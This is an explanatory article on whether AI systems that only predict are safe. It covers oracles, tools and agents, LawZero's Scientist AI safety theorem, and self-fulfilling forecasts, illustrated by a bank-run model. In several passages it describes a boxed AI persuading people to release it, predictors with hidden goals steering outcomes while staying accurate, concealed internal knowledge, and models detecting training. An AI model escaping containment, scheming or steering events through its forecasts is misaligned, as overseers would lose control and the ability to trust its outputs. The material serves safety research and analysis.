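# AI models that only predict: the risk without actuators, and when the separation fails

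## What it means for a model to predict and not act

A predictor is an AI model whose only output is a prediction, such as a probability, a label or the next word of a text. Predictors produce credit scores and many weather forecasts and fraud warnings. A predictor doesn't move, send or buy anything. Some researchers conclude that such a model would be safe to build even if it became far more capable than any human expert, because it could affect the world only through its outputs. Others answer that people act on predictions, so the outputs alone could have enough influence to be unsafe, or that engineers will eventually connect the predictions to machinery. The argument goes back to at least 2012, and one problem with it is that "it only predicts" can mean several things.

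### A model that forecasts a bank run

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once, often because each expects the others to do so. Imagine a model that takes in the latest news and market data every Monday and outputs one number, the probability that a particular bank will suffer a run in the next thirty days. This Monday the number is 4 percent, and an official at the banking regulator reads it.

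The model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, the fixed pattern of calculation that turns inputs into an output. Training sets the parameters, so nobody writes a rule telling the model to raise the probability when the share price drops by a fifth. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, says machine learning improves a system "through exposure to training data" and not through explicit human instructions. Here the training program runs the model over thousands of past weeks at many banks, compares each output with what happened, and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. A common formula sets the loss to −ln(*p*) if the run happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not, where *p* is the probability the model gave. For a forecast of 4 percent, the loss is 0.04 if there is no run and 3.22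 if there is one. The program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. The average is lowest when the model outputs the true probability, provided that the output does not affect whether the run happens.

Every weekend the developer's software adds the week's news, prices and outcomes to the training data and retrains the model. This makes the model self-updating, meaning that its parameters are updated on new data after its first training. Here the updates come from periodic retraining, but other systems update continuously. If a newspaper reported Monday's 4 percent, the training data now include that report.

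A model that only predicts has no actuator, meaning anything that turns a system's output into a change in the world without a person deciding. Motors, payment interfaces and command lines are all actuators. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* also counts people as possible actuators. By that definition, an official who sees a forecast and phones a bank is an actuator, and a model lacks actuators only if nobody reads its output. The narrower definition suits the safety debate better, because a person can ignore a forecast, while a program wired to it will act on it every time.

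The distinction between a model and the system around it also matters. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find where the boundary lies. They define a model as trained parameters plus architecture. A system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs, and "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model". In one of their examples, the model inside a game-playing program outputs a probability for each possible action, and the surrounding software carries the action out. This makes it hard to call a model safe because it only predicts, since the game-playing model, taken alone, outputs only probabilities, just like the model at the regulator. The two differ in the software around them and in how training picked their parameters,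 but you can't see either difference in the format of the output.

### Oracles, tools and agents

An oracle is an AI system confined to answering questions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, first suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined how to use and control an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong imagines a machine that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages.

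Armstrong did not think that confinement made a superintelligent machine safe, because it could persuade someone to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had tested this by playing a boxed AI against five people who would each win ten dollars if they kept it boxed. He persuaded three of them to release it. Five role-plays with such small stakes are weak evidence about real systems, but they show that the oracle literature had in mind a machine that might try to escape. To guard against such a machine, Armstrong suggested restricting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", resetting it after each run, and choosing at random which answers to check after it had given them. He still thought oracles worth pursuing, partly because people who disagree about nearly everything else could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. An AI that acted on its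 own in the world would need somebody's values, and people would disagree about whose to give it.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the idea of tool AI in May 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that any powerful AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. It does not drive the car, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings to see another.

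Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions that both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given an existing data set *D*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool tells its user what *A* is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can turn either one into the other by changing the last step. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this separation and suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence in general does too.

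Karnofsky insisted that a tool is different from a boxed oracle. Writers on oracles imagined a confined machine with its own aims, whereas a tool has no aims to contain. A tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to display its results in a deliberately deceptive way. He also addressed the worry that scoring options well might require gathering information, which is already a kind of acting. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed and can suggest collecting more if that would help. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, which credits Karnofsky with the term, also records Yudkowsky's reply, published a month later, that tool AI runs into similar difficulties of specification and safety.

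The bank-run model is simpler than Karnofsky's tool because it doesn't rank actions. But a user could easily turn it into a tool for planning rescues by giving it ten possible rescue plans and sorting them by the probabilities it returns.

An agent is a system that chooses its outputs for what they will bring about. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test. A system is an agent if it would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing what to do) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their first example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse goes right. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse learns of it, the mouse goes left. A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring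 would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that, for most AI trained by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, generally is not.

For the bank's model, the test may give a different answer over a few months than it does within a single week. Suppose the regulator starts guaranteeing every deposit whenever the forecast passes 10 percent. The model will compute its next output just as it would have without the guarantees, but after several weekends of retraining on data that reflects them, it may compute its outputs differently. The system to examine for agency is therefore the model together with its retraining. Adaptation alone does not prove that this system is steering anything, because a forecaster optimized only for accuracy would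 also adapt to the guarantees. But Kenton and colleagues hold that only a system that adapts in this way can be said to be trying to influence something systematically.

### Three claims inside one sentence

A system is an oracle if it is confined, a tool if a person does the acting, and an agent if it chooses outputs for their effects. The argument "it only predicts, so it is safe" conflates these properties. It depends on three claims, each of which can be false even if the other two are true. The *causal claim* is that the model affects the world only through its outputs, the *motivational claim* is that nothing selects those outputs for their effects, and the *practical claim* is that nobody will connect the outputs to actuators.

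Suppose the software around the bank-run model requests every available document about the bank from a commercial news service, which publishes a list of the companies its customers look up most. The bank rises to the top of the list, traders wonder why, and a rumour starts. That week's forecast was 2 percent, and nobody had opened it. The motivational and practical claims still hold, because nothing had selected the forecast for its effects and no machine was set up to act on it. The causal claim fails, because the damage came from a side effect of computing the forecast.

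Some side effects are unavoidable. Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) proposed a bright-line rule that highly capable AI may do nothing except output pixels onto a screen. A commenter objected that a machine cannot change pixels without also changing the voltages in its transistors, the electromagnetic field around the monitor and the firing of neurons in whoever reads the text. Byrnes replied that he was assuming a solution to such problems, not arguing that they were easy. He has since marked the post as old and partly wrong. For a forecasting model on an ordinary server, the voltages hardly matter, but the document requests might. The causal claim is never literally true of a running computer and is at best a close enough approximation.

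The motivational claim can fail just because the developer chooses between models by their loss. Suppose the developer tries out several versions of the model, publishes each one's forecasts for a few months and keeps the version with the lowest loss. Depositors ignore any forecast below 50 percent. One version gives a group of shaky banks a 30 percent chance of a run, which is correct, and its average loss on them is 0.61. Another version gives the same banks 95 percent. Depositors see the forecast and panic, the runs happen, and the loss is 0.05. The developer keeps the second version, because the loss doesn't depend on why a forecast came true. The causal claim still holds, since every effect passed through a published output, and so does the practical claim, since only people acted on it. Researchers call a forecast that changes the probability of the thing it predicts a performative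 prediction.

One reader raised this problem in the comments on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, arguing that the real danger of an oracle is self-fulfilling prophecies, which a system built to be correct could issue "without regard for human values". Another replied that the oracle would aim only to answer the current question, so it would have no motive to influence later ones. That is a fair point about later questions, but the alarmist version benefits from its influence on the current one. It is much harder to say whether ordinary training has the same result when no developer runs a contest.

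A single employee can make the practical claim false. An investment fund subscribes to the forecasts, and someone there writes a few lines of code that withdraw the fund's deposits whenever the probability passes 20 percent. The model itself hasn't changed. It still affects the world only through its outputs, and nothing selects those outputs for their effects as long as nobody retrains it on the fund's profits. But the code has given it an actuator. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described routinely writing programs that answer a question and, once they answer reliably, letting them act "on as little human input as possible". Byrnes's readers asked about a milder case, a voice assistant that gives the weather and can also call the emergency services. Byrnes said this assistant would count as an agent.

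Four routes of influence lead out of the bank-run model, and they bear on the claims differently.

| Route | In the bank-run example | Claim at stake |
|---|---|---|
| People who read the output | A depositor sees 95 percent and withdraws | None: all three can hold |
| Software that executes the output | The fund's code moves its deposits | Practical |
| Later training data | News reports of the forecast, and the withdrawals it caused, enter the next retraining | Motivational, if retraining favours outputs for their past effects |
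| Physical or computational side effects | Document requests push the bank up a public list | Causal |

The top row is especially important because, under the causal claim, outputs still affect the world, and the other two claims don't limit what readers do with them. A model that satisfied all three could still start a bank run because people believed its prediction.

Today's leading language models began as predictors, trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text with a loss much like the one above. Developers then fine-tuned them, which Sun and colleagues point out makes a model a less accurate representation of its original data. For instance, a fine-tuned model produces far less offensive text than random sampling from that data would. Much of this later training rewards a model for completing tasks, and companies now mostly run the leading models as agents, inside software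 that executes the commands they output and feeds back the results. These systems still output one word after another, but the motivational and practical claims no longer describe them. Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's institute LawZero, is an attempt to build a highly capable predictor for which the motivational claim stays true.

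## The case that a predictor without goals is safe

Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit that exists to build Scientist AI, have made the strongest current case that a predictor can stay safe however capable it becomes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the design that February in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explained it without mathematics in *The Scientist AI*. That summer, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) tried to prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

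### Intelligence without goals

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that agency depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are what a system's surroundings allow it to do. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has a high degree of all three, so removing any one should remove much of the danger. Even a highly intelligent system can't affect the world without affordances, and has no reason to change it in any particular way without goals. LawZero wants to restrict affordances, remove goals as far as possible and keep the intelligence.

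A predictor without goals is meant to be neutral in the way the laws of physics are. Gravity pulls an apple down no matter who is under the tree, and a very good simulator of physics would make excellent predictions without preferring any of them to come true. On this view, ordinary machine learning can be neutral in the same way. A classifier trained with a standard log loss has no goal, but it would have a preference if its developer doubled the weight on one class. By that standard, the bank-run model has no goal, though it would acquire a slight one if the regulator decided to count missed runs twice as heavily as false alarms.

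Limiting a predictor's affordances protects less than it seems to, because a forecast that an official reads is itself an affordance. Any useful predictor has some affordances, so the safety case depends mostly on the absence of goals. Bengio and colleagues hope to train Scientist AI so that it never develops goals, whereas Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in earlier work on oracles, asked how to contain a machine that might already have the goal of escaping.

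Bengio and colleagues attribute the goals of current models to two training practices. The first is training on text that people wrote to persuade, entertain or get something, which teaches models how people pursue goals as well as what people know. The second is rewarding outputs that human evaluators like, which favours outputs for their effect on the evaluator. They call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's statements, with flattery as a mild example. Their design is meant to prevent imitation by changing the data and approval-seeking by changing the training.

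### From raw text to a guarded answer

Suppose a newspaper prints the sentence "the bank is insolvent". An ordinary language model trains on the sentence as it stands and becomes a little more likely to output it. LawZero would first rewrite the sentence as a record that this newspaper printed those words on that date, which is true even if the bank is solvent. This step is called contextualisation. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would start repeating the claim, while one trained on contextualised text would learn more about the people who make it.

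Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter the dataset as plain facts. Everything else, including most of what scientists publish, enters as a communication act, a record that somebody said something. Because this leaves few plain facts to learn from, the design requires the predictor to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever a record states that someone asserted X. "X is true" is a latent variable, which the predictor never observes and has to infer from its effects. A helper model called the Explainer proposes such variables, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. This gives the predictor practice at judging whether claims are true on every subject people write about. Users later phrase their questions in the same form as the plain facts to get the predictor's estimate of the truth, not its prediction of what a person would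 say.

There is some indirect evidence that prediction can teach a model to track truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which every subject has exactly one correct attribute. Each training example contains two subject–attribute pairs, either both correct or both with random wrong attributes, so a model can predict the second pair better if it works out from the first whether the example is truthful. The toy world reproduced a pattern also found in large language models, whose internal activity separates true statements from false ones along a straight line. But its errors were uniformly random. In the real world, thousands of people often repeat the same falsehood, which makes it much harder to tell from a fact. Contextualisation itself still has no finished algorithm, only a list of requirements.

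The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after combining starting beliefs, called the prior, with all the evidence. In an invented example, the model's prior probability that the bank is insolvent is 2 percent. The newspaper would print the story 60 percent of the time if the bank were insolvent and 3 percent of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03), which is 29 percent. If the newspaper printed such stories equally often about sound and insolvent banks, the posterior would stay at 2 percent, however many copies of the story appeared in the data.

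The posterior P(y | x) is the probability of a statement *y* in a context *x*, given a fixed dataset D and a prior P₀ that favours explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for every sentence in a natural language, so a neural network Q learns to approximate it by minimising a loss that reaches zero only when Q and the posterior agree on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computation, and never on what those answers would cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong, but their 2025 proposal adds that more computing power should make it both safer and more accurate, because the training problem has only one solution and more computation brings the network closer to it.

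Users reach the predictor only through a scaffold, ordinary program code that selects the queries and handles the answers. Before releasing a forecast, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the forecast is released and if it isn't. If the difference is too large, a guardrail withholds the forecast. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would cause a harm on the designers' list, so the guardrail withholds the number.

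The formal version measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a run on the bank is 4 percent if the forecast stays private and 9 percent if it is published. Publication raises the log-odds by 0.86, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the forecast. This is how Bengio and colleagues address the case where an honest forecast starts the run. The system as a whole responds to consequences, but through code that people can read and audit, while the predictor's parameters contain no preference. The comparison works best where withholding a forecast is harmless. Depositors who expect a number every Monday might panic if none appeared, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

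### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is that training be consequence-invariant. No signal may reward, penalise, rank or select a model because of the effects of its released answers, or because of the effects anyone predicts or wants them to have. The rule covers the loss, the method of updating the parameters and the choice between saved versions of the model. It would rule out the selection process that favoured the alarmist version of the bank-run model.

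In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) also ruled out training on imagined consequences. A model might work out that a biased forecast would persuade engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its later errors. If training rewarded lower expected future errors, it would reward that forecast even though the model had never interacted with the outside world.

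The predictor may still learn what effects its forecasts have. Training can include questions such as "if 95 percent were published, how likely would a run be?", so long as the answer doesn't feed back and favour one forecast over another. The scaffold then searches for a forecast that the predictor would still give after taking its publication into account. If there are several, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. The outcomes of published forecasts may also enter a later, larger dataset as ordinary observations for a new training run, so a model retrained every weekend can comply with the rule in that limited sense.

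A predictor can steer an outcome even when all its forecasts are accurate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast gives a step to the right a probability between 25 and 75 percent, that becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a goal could therefore steer the number to, say, +10, and nobody checking the forecasts against the outcomes would find an error. It would forecast a probable step right whenever the number was below +10 and a probable step left whenever it was above.

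If the prior treats left and right alike, a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirrored answers when the two are swapped, so if it leans right at −5, it must lean left just as strongly at +5. The strategy for reaching +10 leans right at both points, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't follow it. A strategy for bringing the number back to zero is still allowed, because it is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap. It also requires the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained model is bound to make lopsided errors, and it concedes that outsiders could hardly verify this symmetry by watching how a model behaves.

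### The safety bound

A real predictor will always differ somewhat from the exact posterior, and some of the differences might be dangerous. The main theorem limits how often training produces a predictor of that kind. The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and an acceptable increase in its log-odds. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the event by more than that, compared with a system that refused every question. At every step of training, then,

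probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into loss bands. Predictors in the same band are about equally accurate overall but make their errors in different places. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band.

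The numbers in this example are invented, and the fractions are per billion predictors.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Increase through training | Dangerous after training | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | ×10 | 10 | 1% |
| Middle | 4 | ×50 | 200 | 9% |
| Low | 2 | ×20 | 40 | 90% |

R_shell is 4 per billion and C_bad is 50, so the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 200 per billion, or one in five million. The actual chance in the example is about 54 per billion, which is the average of the last fractions, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band. The bound is higher because it is calculated as if the model were certain to land in the worst band.

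The proof is short because an average over the bands can't exceed the worst band. It doesn't show that either factor is small, and it requires only that C_bad be finite. If training multiplied the dangerous fraction by a billion, the bound in the example would be 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that both factors are small.

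The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes coordination. Bengio compared causing such harm to winning at the game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might take 100 crucial turns of conversation with each, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, about one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

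But errors often have a common cause. A predictor that hasn't learned that flattery can harm a vulnerable person may misjudge all 10,000 turns at once, and one gap in its knowledge is far more common than 10,000 separate accidents. The paper calls the independence calculation a heuristic that the theorem doesn't need. It also warns that dangerous predictors would no longer be rare if the relevant errors lay along directions in which a model can vary a lot with little effect on its loss. How often that happens in large networks is an empirical question that is hard to study, because R_shell covers untrained networks that happen to be as accurate as a trained model, and these are far too rare to collect. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among models with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

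The argument for a small C_bad is that training has no way to find the dangerous predictors. They are rare, and consequence-invariant training provides no signal that gets stronger near one. Training could still concentrate on them by accident if they shared some feature that it favours for other reasons. One proposed check is to compare models with similar losses and see whether quantities available to the training program, such as gradients, predict which models are dangerous. If they do, C_bad may be large.

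The bound also assumes that the exact posterior is safe once it is behind the guardrail, an assumption that is equally important and easier to overlook. But the guardrail examines only one release at a time. If each published forecast raises the log-odds of a run by 0.01, far below any sensible threshold, and the effects add up, 500 forecasts raise the risk from 4 percent to 86 percent. According to the paper, developers must separately check or assume that the total stays acceptable. Harm is also measured by the posterior's own estimates, so hazards that the dataset gives no hint of don't count.

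Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality and prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. They argue, but do not prove, that both factors are small and that plain-fact questions will keep their intended meaning on subjects where the dataset contains almost no plain facts. For anyone who doubts that C_bad is small, they offer a weaker result. With enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the predictor is also safe in the limit. This result does not cover a model whose training stops before that limit, as all training does.

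### Goals that arise inside the model

Training might produce a goal without ever rewarding one. A capable predictor makes many small decisions, such as which inputs to examine, which calculations to run first and when to stop. Training shapes these decisions to improve accuracy. If the model can later get more computing power or make the world easier to predict, it might use those options to improve accuracy too. It could then steer events as though accuracy were its goal, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

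Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. A predictor that underestimates harm counts as dangerous if the result is dangerous, whether the cause is an inner goal or a mistake, and the two factors apply in both cases. They also require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so that systematic underestimates raise the loss. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. A model can also describe agents without being one. A posterior that gave weight to the possibility of a hidden schemer behind some of its data would predict more harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

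The reply is sound within its limits, but it shifts the dispute to the size of C_bad. In the reply, any overlap between useful features and dangerous ones counts as an accidental correlation. Critics can answer that the overlap is systematic, because if the machinery that makes a model good at hard predictions also pursues goals, then training favours dangerous predictors by favouring capable ones. The theorem does not exclude this. We can therefore learn more about C_bad from experiments on whether predictors learn to steer than from further algebra.

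One point in favour of safety is that training on a fixed dataset gives a model very little to gain from scheming. Every answer that counts towards the loss is already settled, so manipulating people can't improve the score. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of two theories that explain all past observations equally well. A human scientist would want to run an experiment to decide between them, whereas Scientist AI would only average over the two.

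### Knowledge the model does not express

A related worry is that the model represents information internally that its answers don't reveal. Suppose the bank's accounts are fraudulent, and the bank-run model represents this internally because it helps to predict later news. Asked whether the accounts are accurate, the model might still output what a respectable analyst would have written. Getting a model to report what it internally represents is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. This problem directly threatens Scientist AI, because a guardrail can only be as reliable as the predictor's answers about harm.

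Contextualisation is meant to help here by giving the model one wording for what people say and another for what is true. The Explainer must also put the reasons behind a forecast into ordinary sentences. The predictor assigns each sentence a probability, and these probabilities are used to compute the final answer. An explanation that sounded good but didn't reflect the actual calculation would therefore tend to produce inconsistencies that raise the loss.

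Bengio claims only a partial solution, in which a fully trained predictor may fail to report what it has learned but won't assign high confidence to a false statement. Training rewards confidence only about statements that are definitely true or false, so where the model fails to generalise it should answer "unknown", and a cautious guardrail can treat that answer as a reason to refuse. Most questions about harm concern an uncertain future and have no definite answer yet, so Bengio proposes asking about the probability of harm instead. A statement such as "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is definitely true or false, and a model with enough computation could compute which.

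The guarantee holds on average over many questions and only as computation grows. Bengio and colleagues count it as a failure when, for instance, the predictor puts the probability of a harm below 5 percent although the posterior puts it above 10 percent. If the predictor converges on the posterior across the questions people actually ask, the share of such failures approaches zero. Any particular question may still get an overconfident answer, and the questions that matter most for safety may be unusual. Bengio and colleagues concede that ELK is not fully resolved, because a network may contain knowledge that it cannot express in sentences. They answer that a model with such hidden knowledge would still need a large, coordinated pattern of errors to do serious harm, so their answer again depends on the bound.

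An audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme was likely to be hardest. Bengio named a similar problem, that the meaning of the latent variables might drift, so that "this action is harmless" came to mean something slightly different inside the model. Bengio had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and proposed comparing how the model uses such sentences with how an ordinary language model uses them.

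### Effects that bypass the output

All of this concerns released answers. A running computer also draws power, occupies a machine and fetches data, and the bank-run model's document requests did damage even though no one opened the forecast. The safety theorem doesn't cover such cases because it compares a world in which the system releases an answer with one in which it releases none. The computation happens in both, so any harm it does cancels out. If answers can't influence the harmful event, the formal risk is zero, even if something else about the machine could cause the event. The theorem therefore assumes the causal claim, that the model affects the world only through its outputs.

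The replies to this objection are mostly about motive. Training never rewards side effects, so any that occur should be accidental rather than deliberate. In particular, a model gains nothing by influencing which data people collect in future, because the data for its current training run are already fixed. This is a good reason to expect few deliberate side effects, but it doesn't protect against accidental ones, which engineers have to prevent as they would on any other server.

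The argument also assumes that the machine computes the loss as written. If the model's computation could disturb the hardware or software that records its loss, training might favour computations that do so, and no rule about the loss formula would prevent that. The remedy is to isolate and secure the machine. Bengio and colleagues credit earlier work on containing AI, but their theorem doesn't cover the machine that runs the model.

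Choosing what to read is harder to separate from prediction, because a forecaster does better when it can look things up. In this design, the scaffold handles searches and other tool use. Each search must serve the current question, its results must go through contextualisation, and the effects of searching must never be used to train the predictor. If a learned component picks the searches, it should be judged by how well they improve the approximation of the posterior. Under these rules, nothing would favour a search because it started a rumour, although a search could still start one.

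### What the case leaves out, and what anyone has tested

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety case, describes the case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers one danger, a predictor that develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, one-off honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also set aside groups of interacting predictors, questions designed to fool the model, and developers who rig the prior or the data.

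These exclusions cover much of what people would do with the system. A predictor that can identify which chess move is most likely to win needs very little extra code to play chess. The first use LawZero has in mind is checking the actions of other companies' AI agents, so from the start the predictor would be part of a larger system whose safety the theorem doesn't address.

To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access. They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask only plain-fact questions, not questions about the behaviour of agents, and if another copy of the system filtered out harmful requests. Their example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Read literally, though, the rule would also block the regulator's question, because a bank run consists of depositors deciding to withdraw their money. It would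 block much of what people most want to forecast, including elections and wars, for the same reason.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the predictor itself. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experiment, which used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could often identify the sentence with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is in training, which would matter for any safety test that a model might recognise. The experiment provides no evidence about contextualisation, consequence-invariant training or either factor in the bound. The safety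 paper proposes experiments on these, such as checking whether the predictor's answers survive paraphrase and translation, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X".

Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Those products may differ from the system in the theorem. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes about 40 staff whose immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to existing models, and a vice-president who hoped to integrate LawZero's methods into what other companies had already built. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare assumes that training starts from a network with random parameters, and the paper specifies that the predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. Developers would need a new argument that R_shell is small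 if they started from a network that had already learned to imitate people, or if they updated last week's model every weekend instead of starting again from random parameters.

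## The case that a prediction people read is already an action

Even a predictor with no goals can change events, because people consult forecasts to decide what to do. Removing actuators ensures that a person decides before anything happens, but the forecast is still one of the causes of what follows.

Hardly anyone disputes this, and LawZero's guardrail exists because honest forecasts can do harm. A more contested claim is that "be accurate" is no longer a neutral instruction once a forecast affects its own outcome. Several different forecasts may each be accurate if published, because each would lead to a different outcome, and an inaccurate forecast may score better than any of them. Economists worked out some of the mathematics in the 1950s.

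### From economic forecasting to AI oracles

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could not make economic forecasting possible. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell his argument that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Morgenstern thought this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature.

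Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton drew the same contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), observing that predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit, whereas a rumour can ruin a bank. In his parable, set in 1932, the fictional Last National Bank is solvent when a rumour spreads that it isn't. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. A rumour has no goals, intelligence or actuators, so a prediction can do damage without them.

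Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first and comes true because people act on it. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it. Traffic forecasts can fail this way when an app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers switch to it, filling it up.

Morgenstern had assumed that a forecaster could not allow for the public's reaction to a forecast. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true, using prices as their example. Herbert Simon studied the same problem that year in elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all concluded that a correct public prediction is possible in principle if the public's reaction changes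 smoothly with the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rorke raised the problem for AI oracles in 2017. In a later AI Alignment Forum post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagined a highly trusted oracle that someone asks about the stock market. People buy if it predicts that prices will rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true, and we can't use accuracy to decide which one it should give. We might want it to give the answer that is better for humanity, but then somebody has to tell it what is better. Oracles had seemed attractive partly because they would let people avoid that question.

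### Forecasts that stay true after people read them

The *reaction function* f(p) is the probability of an event once somebody has announced that its probability is *p*. If a newspaper reports a 4 percent chance of a run on a bank, and the report raises the chance to 9 percent, then f(0.04) = 0.09. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have read it. For tomorrow's rain, f is constant. If the chance of rain is 30 percent whatever the newspaper prints, 30 percent is the only self-consistent forecast.

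Simon's argument that a self-consistent forecast exists can be shown on a graph, with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from zero to one. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. The reaction function starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because no probability is below zero, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because no probability is above one. If its curve has no breaks, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere.

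When a prediction affects its own outcome, more than one answer may be accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Answers of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each prove accurate, because the answer affects how much money investors provide and how hard everyone works.

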